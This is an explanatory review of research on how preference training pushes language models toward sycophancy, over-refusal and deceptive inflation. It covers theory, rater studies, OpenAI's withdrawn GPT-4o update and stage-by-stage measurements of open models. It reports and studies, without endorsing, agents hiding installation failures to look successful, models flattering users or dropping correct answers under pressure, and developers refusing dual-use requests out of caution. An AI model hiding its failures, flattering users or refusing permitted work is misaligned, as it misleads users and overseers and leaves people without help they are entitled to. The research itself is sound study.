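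They then classify what can go wrong. Work is overrated to the extent that it looks better than it is, and underrated to the extent that it looks worse. If the agent that RLHF favours isn't truly the best, it must show at least one of two faults when compared with the best agent. "Deceptive inflation" means that it looks better and that the judge overrates its work more. "Overjustification" means that the judge underrates its work less but the work itself is worse. The proof starts from the fact that

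$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = \text{average overrating} - \text{average underrating}.$$

The favoured agent looks at least as good as the best one but has a lower true value, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. The judge must therefore overrate it more, or underrate it less, than the best agent. This result requires that the same events always look the same to the judge.

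Both faults appear in simple examples where an agent installs software and the user sees only a log. In one, the agent can suppress error messages. If the user takes a missing message as a sign of success, the agent learns in training to hide its failures, which is deceptive inflation. Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis is similar because it makes the answer look better than it is. In the other example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can print a long log that the user would rather not see. If the user suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job, the agent learns to print the log. This is overjustification, and it resembles the needless tune-up because a competent agent does something worse to avoid looking bad.

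Withholding every suspicious answer in the 80/20 illustration also meets their definition of overjustification, although the name doesn't suit silence well. The best model gives the correct answers, and the judge scores each at −0.2 when it is worth 1. The judge therefore underrates the model by 1.2 on 80% of requests, or 0.96 on average. Withholding reduces the underrating to zero, but it also reduces the true value from 0.8 to zero.

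Judges can also be suspicious of an agent that reports nothing. In one simulation, the judge was 90% confident that an empty log meant a hidden failure, so the agent learned to attempt an installation that it should have skipped because the chance of success was only one in ten. Raters who distrust refusals could similarly push a model towards answering, so judges with a limited view don't always produce over-refusal.

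Lang and colleagues also tried a version of training that took the judge's beliefs into account. It produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases in which ordinary training had failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The method requires knowing what the judge believes. In some tasks, a good outcome and a mediocre one also look identical to the judge, so the ratings don't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

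These simulations are tiny and use artificial judges who weigh every possibility correctly given their beliefs. Lang and colleagues consider that assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. Their theorem shows that a judge's limited view is enough to distort training, even without repeated dealings or a bad type. It doesn't show how large the distortion is in any real system.

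### When speakers who want approval still tell the truth

Wanting a judge's approval does not necessarily lead a speaker to distort the truth. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) study a judge who must choose between two speakers, one who knows the true answer and one who knows nothing. Each speaker wants only to be chosen, and the judge wants to choose the informed one. Their main application is a human rater comparing two chatbots, one with access to the relevant source and one that must make something up.

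The answer is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The judge has her own rough estimate, which is never off by more than a known margin. If a speaker's number differs from her estimate by more than that margin, she can rule him out. If both speakers' numbers are within the margin, they are equally credible.

With a margin of 0.5, an ignorant speaker who says 0 passes the judge's check half the time, while one who says 1 passes only a quarter of the time. If the judge flipped a coin whenever both answers were credible, he would always say 0, the middle value. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as sycophancy because it gives the judge an answer she is already inclined to accept. In the best equilibrium for her, she instead leans towards the less expected answer when both are credible. By their formulas, a guess of 1 that passes the check wins 83% of the time, while a guess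 of 0 that passes wins 42%. Overall, each guess wins about 21% of the time, so the ignorant speaker gains nothing by choosing 0.

The informed speaker then does best by telling the truth. The judge picks him 79% of the time, and she could not do better with any other rule, even one she committed to in advance. The judge's response to surprising answers is the opposite of the motorists' response, which was to turn away from a mechanic because of what he had done.

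Real raters may not behave like this judge. She has no reason to favour the surprising answer, because she thinks both speakers are equally likely to be informed. She favours it only because the equilibrium requires it, and the model has other equilibria, including one in which she learns nothing and chooses at random. A rater who dislikes corrections would favour the unsurprising answer in a tie. The result also depends on the judge choosing between the speakers. If the reward depended only on her belief about who was informed, two credible answers would have to earn the same reward, and the ignorant speaker would go back to safe guesses.

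The set-up also differs from ordinary preference training, where both answers may come from the same model and may both be right or both wrong. Hörner and Onuchic relax the assumption that one speaker knows everything and the other nothing, but they still assume that one knows more than the other. Under this weaker assumption, the better-informed speaker still tells the truth.

Even when the judge follows the best rule, safe guesses can return if correct answers cluster near the values she expects, or if she trusts one speaker more at the start. For example, if she thinks he is 60% likely to be the informed one, and her margin is again 0.5, he never guesses more than two thirds of the way from the middle to either end when he is ignorant. The informed speaker is truthful in all these cases, so in this model only ignorance produces sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of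 Claude 1.3, which retracted correct answers when users asked whether it was sure. Either its judges didn't reward surprising truths as this judge does, or training taught it something other than the best response to those judges.

### A developer and its public

Outside training, customers remember past answers and can leave. A developer decides how readily its model answers dual-use requests. If someone misuses an answer, the public can't easily tell whether giving it was a reasonable risk, and may take the misuse as a sign that the developer was careless.

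The consequences of answering are also more visible than those of refusing. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) models an advisor who recommends either a safe option or a risky project. Everyone sees whether a project she recommends succeeds, but nobody sees how one she didn't recommend would have turned out, so safe advice leaves her reputation unchanged.

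Suppose an advisor is equally likely to be able or not, and a project's possible gain equals its possible loss, so she ought to recommend it whenever success is at least as likely as failure. With one choice of values in the model's formulas, a success raises her reputation from 50% to 56% and a failure lowers it to 40%. If she recommends a project with even odds, she can expect a reputation of 48%, compared with the 50% she keeps by playing safe. She will therefore recommend a project only if its odds are better than even, although she isn't biased or averse to risk. The model has no bad type of advisor, only less able ones.

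For a developer, refusing a dual-use request is safer than answering it. The incentive to refuse may be even stronger than in the model, because the public rarely hears about a defender who got good help, while an attack that used a chatbot makes the news. But a refused customer notices, and can complain or switch to a competitor.

Hugging Face's staff did both after commercial guardrails blocked their investigation. Their reason resembles that of the motorists, who stay away because they expect a tune-up whatever the car needs. But Hugging Face learned of the problem by running into it, and it turned to another model for one task, whereas in the collapsed market nobody hires anyone. Business clients and regulators also deal with developers for years, so they have a reason to find out which developers are careful that one-time motorists lack. The theory therefore describes a developer's temptation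 better than it predicts a market collapse.

Reputation may also make the most respected developers the most cautious. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), Lukyanov and Vlasova show that an expert recommends the risky option only when its chance of success exceeds

$$\frac{\text{reputation lost by failure}}{\text{reputation gained by success} + \text{reputation lost by failure}}.$$

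If failure does as much harm as success does good, the threshold is a 50% chance of success, and if it does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%. An expert with a better reputation needs stronger evidence if the harm from failure grows with reputation faster than the gain from success does. If this is true of AI companies, the best-regarded ones should refuse more dual-use requests than others with similar models, though differences in their rules and legal exposure would make them hard to compare.

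### Four predictions

The hypothesis makes testable predictions about training. Some of them would also hold if judges merely disliked certain answers, so the table compares the two explanations.

| Test | If judges are suspicious | If judges are displeased |
|---|---|---|
| Compare correct answers that differ only in how they look | The suspicious look lowers the score | An unwelcome look lowers the score |
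| Make the answers harder to check | The loss grows | The loss stays about the same |
| Train harder against the scores | The model avoids the look more and more | The model avoids the look more and more |
| Show the judge the hidden state | The loss disappears | The loss remains |

Comparing how answers look and training harder can show that a bias exists and that it matters, but not what causes it. Only tests that vary how hard answers are to check, or that reveal the hidden state, can distinguish suspicion from displeasure. Both causes may operate at once, in which case revealing the hidden state should remove part of the loss.

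An experimenter doesn't need to reveal the hidden state perfectly. In the 80/20 illustration, if the judge has a check that classifies each answer correctly 90% of the time and combines its result with the original mix, correct answers would score about +0.44 on average and harmful ones about −2.75. A model that can distinguish the two would then learn to give all the correct answers and withhold the rest, recovering the full 0.8 per request. With these numbers, the check needs to be right about 75% of the time for this to work.

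The mechanic's problem is harder to fix than the model's. Ely and colleagues proved that a mechanic who is patient enough still loses nearly everything unless the news about his repairs is perfect, because one more bad sign can end his career. A model in training has no career to lose, and an occasional unfair score matters little if correct answers score well on average. If suspicion is the cause, even moderately reliable checking should bring back many of the lost answers.

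## Do human raters mark down correct answers that users do not want to hear?

Human raters sometimes mark down correct answers that users do not want to hear. When outside raters compare a well-explained correction with a convincing falsehood, they usually choose the correction, but less reliably as the falsehood becomes more plausible. People who ask about their own conduct give higher ratings to answers that side with them. Neither finding shows that raters are suspicious in the way the reputation models require, because raters may enjoy agreement or share the user's mistake.

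### Corrections against convincing falsehoods

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues analyzed human raters' comparisons of answers, which Anthropic had already collected for training assistants. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was friendlier, more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the human rater's choice from those features. It predicted about 71% of choices correctly on new pairs, roughly as good as a large reward model trained on the same data.

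Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and this was consistently among the strongest predictors of their choice. They also favoured truthful answers. The preference for agreement was slight, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but training can magnify a slight preference. The analysis controlled for truthfulness only as well as GPT-4 could judge it. Users are often right, so some of the apparent preference for agreement may have been a preference for accuracy.

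Sharma and colleagues then tested cases where the user was wrong. They sorted 266 misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each one being true. The easiest level included "vaccines are dangerous", and the hardest included "the sun looks yellow from space". For each misconception they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer. To make the sycophantic answer as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 attempts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

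The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. A judge that distrusts corrections it can't check would show this pattern, since an explanation gives it something to check. But an explanation also makes a correction more informative, and raters may reward that whether or not they doubt the correction.

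Human raters compared only sycophantic answers with explained corrections. Five crowd-workers without internet access judged each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. This fits the prediction that suspicious judges penalise correct answers more when they are harder to check. A simpler explanation is that the raters believed some of the harder misconceptions themselves.

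Some of the raters who sided with the user may have been right. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of their "misconceptions" might be true. Any true ones would tend to be at the hardest level, because statements were put there if Claude 2 believed them. That level has several debatable claims, including that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking.

The crowd-workers were also not the users who held the misconceptions, so they had little reason to resent the corrections. The experiment therefore measures how well people can tell the truth from a persuasive falsehood, not how they react when an answer contradicts them.

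### Answers about the user's own conduct

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied advice on personal matters, where the user has more at stake. They first compared 11 models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for advice, counting how often answers clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do.

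They summarise the result as the models affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the 49% is a difference in percentage points. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, give the counts for the advice requests. Humans approved in 39% of their clear verdicts, while the models ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%. That average is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high. A relative increase of 49% would have brought the models only to 58%.

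The published figure of 49 is probably an average over three collections of prompts. The second contained 2,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the models sided with the user in 51% of them. The human rate was zero because the researchers chose only disputes in which the forum had blamed the user. The third contained statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, and the models approved in 47% of their clear verdicts.

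The figures for advice requests all exclude answers that took no clear position, which were the majority from both humans and models. With those answers included, the models explicitly approved in about 25% of cases and the humans in about 12%, and two of the 11 models approved about as often as the humans or less. The human answers came from newspaper columnists and top-voted Reddit comments, which may be blunter than the advice people get from friends. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a reply to a critic, the researchers accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider.

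Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to find out how users react to such answers. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a Reddit dispute and read one reply. In one dispute, the user announces a pregnancy at a family Christmas in the home of a sister-in-law who had miscarried three weeks earlier. The reply either defended the user or called the announcement inconsiderate. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

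The table gives the estimated effect of an agreeing reply compared with a disapproving one, in points on scales that run up to 7. "Moral trust" combines ratings of qualities such as truthfulness, integrity and goodwill.

| Rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
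| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Moral trust in the adviser | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The replies also affected the letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

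The quality ratings matter most for training. The difference of 0.46 in the live chat is modest. Its confidence interval suggests that ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random user of the agreeing chatbot would give a higher rating than a random user of the disapproving one about 59% of the time. This is close to the 60% in the earlier illustration of how a reward model learns to favour agreement. However, each participant saw only one kind of answer, and raters who compare two side by side might choose differently.

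It is less clear that these participants marked down *correct* answers. In the imagined disputes, the disapproving reply at least matched the forum's verdict. In the live chat, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, and the disapproving chatbot condemned people whatever they had done. Some of them must have been in the right and had good reason to rate it low. The disapproving replies could also be harsh. The one about the pregnancy suggested that the user's insensitivity was why the sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. The researchers included no neutral reply for comparison, partly because participants in earlier tests often took neutrality as approval. Participants could therefore have been rewarding agreement, penalizing harshness, or both.

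### Pleasure, shared belief or suspicion

A rater may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because agreement is pleasant, or because the rater shares the user's false belief and thinks the answer is more accurate. A rater with no opinion on the matter may suspect that a speaker who contradicts the user is careless or ill-intentioned. Of these three reasons, only the last fits the reputation models.

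Showing raters the truth can distinguish suspicion from pleasure, but not from shared belief. A rater who shares the patient's wrong diagnosis will also change the score after seeing the biopsy result, so this method is less useful for identifying suspicion than it earlier seemed. To tell suspicion from shared belief, an experimenter has to change what raters know about the speaker or use raters who don't already have an opinion.

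In the live chats of Cheng and colleagues, people who thought they had behaved well would find an agreeing answer both pleasant and accurate, so pleasure and shared belief went together. Sharma's outside raters had less to gain from agreement, so pleasure doesn't explain their mistakes well. The misconceptions were difficult and the false answers were persuasive, which is enough to explain the mistakes without assuming any distrust of the speaker.

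The best evidence for suspecting that raters mark down unwelcome correct answers comes from experiments that did not involve AI. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports 11 experiments on whether people dislike those who bring them bad news. In the first, described in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019), a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether the participant won $2, and a colleague read out the result. Participants who lost rated the colleague as less likeable than winners did, although the colleague had only read out the number.

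The dislike applied only to the person who delivered the news. In another experiment, participants imagined a hospital visit in which one nurse gave them a biopsy result and another booked their next appointment. When the result was bad, they liked only the first nurse less. Participants also reacted more strongly when bad news made less sense, as when an airline gave their flight's departure slot to another plane.

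John and colleagues examined motives by letting people bet 50 cents on whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who lost were less fond of the assistant who told them the result, and also thought she had been hoping they would lose. Across three experiments, people who attributed worse motives to a messenger disliked that messenger more. In two more experiments, the researchers varied the messenger's motives, and participants who learned that the messenger meant well felt less dislike. These two experiments are better evidence than the correlations, because people who already dislike someone may invent bad motives afterwards.

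The motorists' suspicion is reasonable because bad mechanics do replace more engines, but a lost draw reveals nothing about the person who reads it out. Nobody doubted the result of the draw, so proof that it was true could not have removed the dislike of that person. If raters react to an AI's corrections in the same way, a correction could lose marks even after the rater has seen the biopsy result. Convincing the rater that the adviser means well might then help more than further evidence about the diagnosis.

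It is unclear how far this applies to raters, because the experiments mostly measured whether people liked the messenger, though in one experiment people also judged the messenger less competent. Raters score answers, and may give a high score to an answer they don't like. John and colleagues also found that disliking a messenger is distinct from disliking information one disagrees with. A correction can be both bad news and a disagreement, so it may provoke both reactions.

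### Do people suspect an AI that disagrees with them?

Some evidence suggests that they do. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a preprint with three experiments in which participants saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. This result is consistent with suspicion, since participants took disagreement as evidence about the chatbot, but it is equally consistent with shared belief, since people who are sure of their opinion would also call a chatbot biased for rejecting it.

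The results from Cheng and colleagues are mixed. Participants placed less moral trust in the disapproving adviser, meaning they saw it as less truthful and well-meaning. But that measure also covers whether the adviser is considerate, and a harsh reply would lower that rating even if participants did not doubt the adviser's honesty or intentions. Participants rated the disapproving replies about as objective as the approving ones, according to Fortune (2026). If they had thought the disapproving adviser was prejudiced against them, they should have rated it as less objective.

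One of their experiments does show that people's beliefs about a speaker affect their ratings. Participants who were told that a person had written a reply rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who were told that an AI had written the same reply. This difference was about 70% as large as the effect of agreement in the same experiment. But a general preference for human advice is different from suspecting that anyone who contradicts you is careless or hostile.

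### When people notice the flattery

People may also distrust a speaker who agrees too readily, and if so, a correction would improve their opinion of the speaker. Shapira and colleagues cite four studies to support the claim that systems seem less trustworthy when they rarely challenge mistaken premises. In 2025, users complained about an OpenAI update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and the company withdrew it, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. Researchers there are now testing how people respond to different levels of sycophancy, and doubt that the case against it is complete.

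In the experiment that varied the tone of replies, Cheng and colleagues' preprint estimates that an agreeing reply earned 0.61 points more moral trust than a disapproving one when the tone was plain and machine-like, but practically no more when the tone was that of a close friend. Warmth and agreement together may have made participants suspect flattery. The friendly tone may also have softened the disapproving reply, since it raised moral trust in that reply by about 0.4 points.

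Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Stanford's news service that sycophantic answers affect even users who recognise them as sycophantic, Fortune reports. When a reply was labelled as the work of an AI, participants trusted it less, but it changed their opinion of their own conduct just as much. A rater might therefore distrust an obviously flattering answer and still come away more convinced of being right, which would make the next correction look more like an error.

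### The missing comparison

When users rate answers about themselves, they may favor answers that please them or answers that match their beliefs, and the evidence doesn't separate these explanations. When outside raters judge factual claims, the evidence best fits a preference for answers that match their beliefs. People do suspect the motives of human messengers, but the experiments with AI advisers haven't shown that this suspicion lowers the scores of correct answers. To distinguish the causes, researchers would need an experiment that gives people the same correct answer under different conditions.

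| Condition | If raters enjoy agreement | If raters share the false belief | If raters suspect the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater isn't the user and has no opinion on the matter | The penalty disappears | The penalty disappears | The penalty remains |
| The rater sees proof that the correction is right | The penalty remains | The penalty disappears | The penalty shrinks or disappears |
| The rater learns that the adviser means well | The penalty remains | Most of the penalty remains | The penalty shrinks |

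The most informative raters would be outsiders who know nothing about the question and have no opinion on it. They could compare two equally well-argued answers, one agreeing with the user and one contradicting the user. They would get no pleasure from the agreement and have no belief to defend, so if they still marked down the contradiction, they would be doing what the motorists do. Sharma's crowd-workers came close to this, but nobody recorded what they believed about each misconception before they read the answers.

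## How does training turn raters' preferences into flattery?

If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, training on their preferences can produce a model that agrees most of the time. Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when this happens. Their account explains only part of sycophancy, because open models already agree with users often before preference training.

### How optimisation multiplies agreement

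The RLHF objective given earlier has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, and $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If one answer's reward is a point higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by 7.4 at $\beta = 2$.

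Now let $A$ be 1 when an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 when it corrects the belief. Shapira and colleagues show that training changes the rate of agreement by

$$P_\beta(A=1) - P_{\text{base}}(A=1) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z_x(\beta)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\; e^{\beta r}\big).$$

Agreement grows exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average weight $e^{\beta r}$ than its corrections. When optimisation is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the change in agreement is roughly $\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, r)$. Whether agreement rises or falls then depends only on the sign of the reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of corrections.

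When raters choose between an agreeing answer and a correction, they pick the agreeing answer with some probability $p$, so the log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the reward model fits the raters perfectly, the reward gap between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds over all such pairs.

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time in every pair that contains one agreeing answer and one correction. The log-odds are $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1, so every agreeing answer scores about one point more than every correction. The table shows how often the trained model would agree with a false belief.

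| Agreement before training | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% |

The raters in this example favour the correction in 27% of pairs, but a model that started by giving the correction 20% of the time almost never gives it after strong optimisation.

Reward models fit raters' preferences imperfectly, so they may fail to learn a weak one. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward gap in favor of agreement is at least the raters' average log-odds of preferring agreement minus $\varepsilon / (\delta(1-\delta))$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the predicted probabilities, and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If the average error is 0.05 and the probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the subtracted term is 0.56. A 73% preference for agreement then guarantees a gap of at least 0.44,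 but a 60% preference, with log-odds of 0.41, does not guarantee a positive gap.

### Why confidence protects a model

The formula for the change can also take this form:

$$\frac{p_1\,(1-p_1)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the starting rate of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of agreeing answers and of corrections. The product $p_1(1-p_1)$ is largest when the model agrees half the time and close to zero when it almost never agrees, so training has very little agreement to amplify in a model that reliably corrects the user.

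This protection weakens as optimisation gets stronger. At $\beta = 10$, the value in the earlier illustration of over-refusal, the model that started at 0.1% would agree 96% of the time. Actual training might not get that far, because the model learns from answers it produces, and at 0.1% it may rarely produce one that agrees.

A model can also know the right answer and still have a high $p_1$, because $p_1$ depends on how often the model agrees after the user has spoken. Yao and colleagues let models answer a question correctly and then had the user reply "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option. The base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, switched its answer on about half the questions, regardless of how confident it had been. That rate leaves as much room for amplification as the formula allows.

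### When a few answers reverse the direction

Raters can favour agreement over correction in most comparisons and still produce a negative average reward gap. Suppose that 80% of agreeing answers are mild and beat corrections 73% of the time, while the other 20% are grovelling and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 59% of its comparisons with corrections. The log-odds of winning are about 1 for mild answers and −4.6 for grovelling ones, so the average reward gap is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-4.6) = -0.12$. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement.

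In this example, that reversal disappears once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.05. Agreement then rises above its starting rate, because grovelling answers can only fall to zero while mild ones keep gaining. At $\beta = 1$, the model agrees 35% of the time, up from 20% at the start, and hardly any of that agreement is grovelling. Raters who punish blatant flattery may therefore end up with a model whose flattery is harder to notice.

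Excellent corrections can instead make training reduce agreement, even when agreeing answers score higher on average. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0, and the tenth scores 3. Agreement then scores 0.7 higher on average, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it rises from 20% to 23% of answers. At $\beta = 2$ it falls to 4%, because the corrections that score 3 gain the most probability. Well-explained corrections, which Sharma's crowd-workers usually preferred to a persuasive falsehood, could have this effect if the model sometimes writes them.

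### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to correct any mistake. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

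The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and did so slightly more often after a challenge than after a suggestion. The share was similar for reward models with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, however, so light training with these reward models should make a model less sycophantic on those prompts.

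The researchers checked this with best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ answers and the user gets the one with the highest reward. This reweights answers much as training does, but by rank instead of raw reward. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative one. Some match was expected, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. Even so, a gap measured on scripted answers predicted the choice among answers that a different model wrote without a script. The researchers also compared one model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards.

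These experiments have several weaknesses. The instruction to support the user may make the prose warmer or more assertive, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for style. Some prompts contain no clear mistake, such as one where the user suggests that the answer to "What is your favorite color?" is blue. Commercial developers often use much larger, private reward models, whose gaps could be smaller or bigger. The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation.

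The mathematics also doesn't depend on why raters prefer agreement. Whether they enjoy it, share the user's belief or distrust the speaker, the reward gap is the same if they make the same choices. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the gap should be largest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person holds the mistaken belief, but they haven't tested this.

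### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT update fits the conjecture, because its added reward came from users judging answers to their own messages. OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the 27th, it had noticed a problem. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

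OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said that besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

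A made-up example shows how this can happen without any change in what people like. Suppose the primary reward scores corrections 1 point higher than agreement, while the thumbs reward scores agreement 2 points higher than corrections. If the thumbs reward makes up a fifth of the total, corrections still lead by 0.4. If its share rises to two fifths, agreement leads by 0.2, and training favors agreement instead.

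OpenAI's checks before release mostly missed the problem. Results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The company had no release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

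The A/B test had the same weakness as the thumbs reward, because both measured whether users liked the answers. A model trained on a reward that favours agreement will do well on such a test. Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said behaviour problems could block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some releases.

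The episode is the best-documented case of user approval making a deployed model more sycophantic, but OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs reward alone. Its account contains no evidence that users suspected corrections of being careless. OpenAI said only that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", which could also happen because users enjoy agreement or share the beliefs expressed.

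### How much sycophancy comes before preference training?

If raters were the main source of sycophancy, it should rise sharply when training on their preferences begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a rise in three open model families whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The study used three tests. In the first, the user disputed a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question. The second measured how often a model sided with the user's opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third counted habits such as excessive validation and indirectness in personal advice.

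| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
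| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged. The largest increases came from supervised fine-tuning, which added 27 to 35 points in the personal-advice test. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions also rose by 11.7 points in its last training stage. Raters' taste for agreement can't easily explain that rise, because this stage rewards answers that a program can verify.

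Yang and colleagues then found a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset evoked it. Fine-tuning examples evoked it about as strongly as preference examples on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all for fine-tuning, and datasets built around personas tended to score high. But in all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data evoked the pattern more than the rejected ones did. Preference data therefore leans towards sycophancy, as the theory of Shapira and colleagues requires, even where its effect on behaviour is small.

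Raters' preferences may contribute more to flattery than these results suggest. Commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the answers in the fine-tuning data, so the open models could have picked up raters' preferences by imitating those answers. The three open models are also small, and their preference training fits them directly to pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Long reinforcement learning might change a commercial system more.

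The high rates at which base models gave way in the first test appear to contradict Yao and colleagues, who found that base models mostly keep a correct answer when the user objects. The results probably differ because the users behind Yao's finding said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while Yang's offered alternatives and escalated to justifications and citations. When Yao's users named another answer, the Llama 3.1 base model, on which Tülu 3 is built, gave way about half the time, close to the 59% Yang and colleagues measured.

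Giving in to a bare objection is still the behaviour that most clearly emerges after pretraining, but preference training has no consistent effect on it. In Tülu 3, the fine-tuned version gave in most readily, and preference training made the model give in less. OLMo 2 gave in more with every stage of training. The theory allows both results because the reward gap can be positive or negative, but nobody has measured the gaps that these two models trained against.

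Pretraining can produce deference before any rater scores a model's answers. People's writing often treats a confident statement as evidence, and a model trained to predict that writing can learn to do the same. Yao's base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as unreliable. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which follows 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, cites evidence that OLMo 2 becomes sensitive to a suggested answer within the first few billion words or word fragments of pretraining.

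The effect of model size depends on the test. Perez's early work found more agreement in larger models, but in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) found that larger models kept their positions longer. They assigned models a position in a debate and had the user keep disagreeing without giving reasons. The smallest of three Qwen2.5 assistants, with 7 billion parameters, gave up its position almost at once, while the largest, with 72 billion, usually held it for all five turns.

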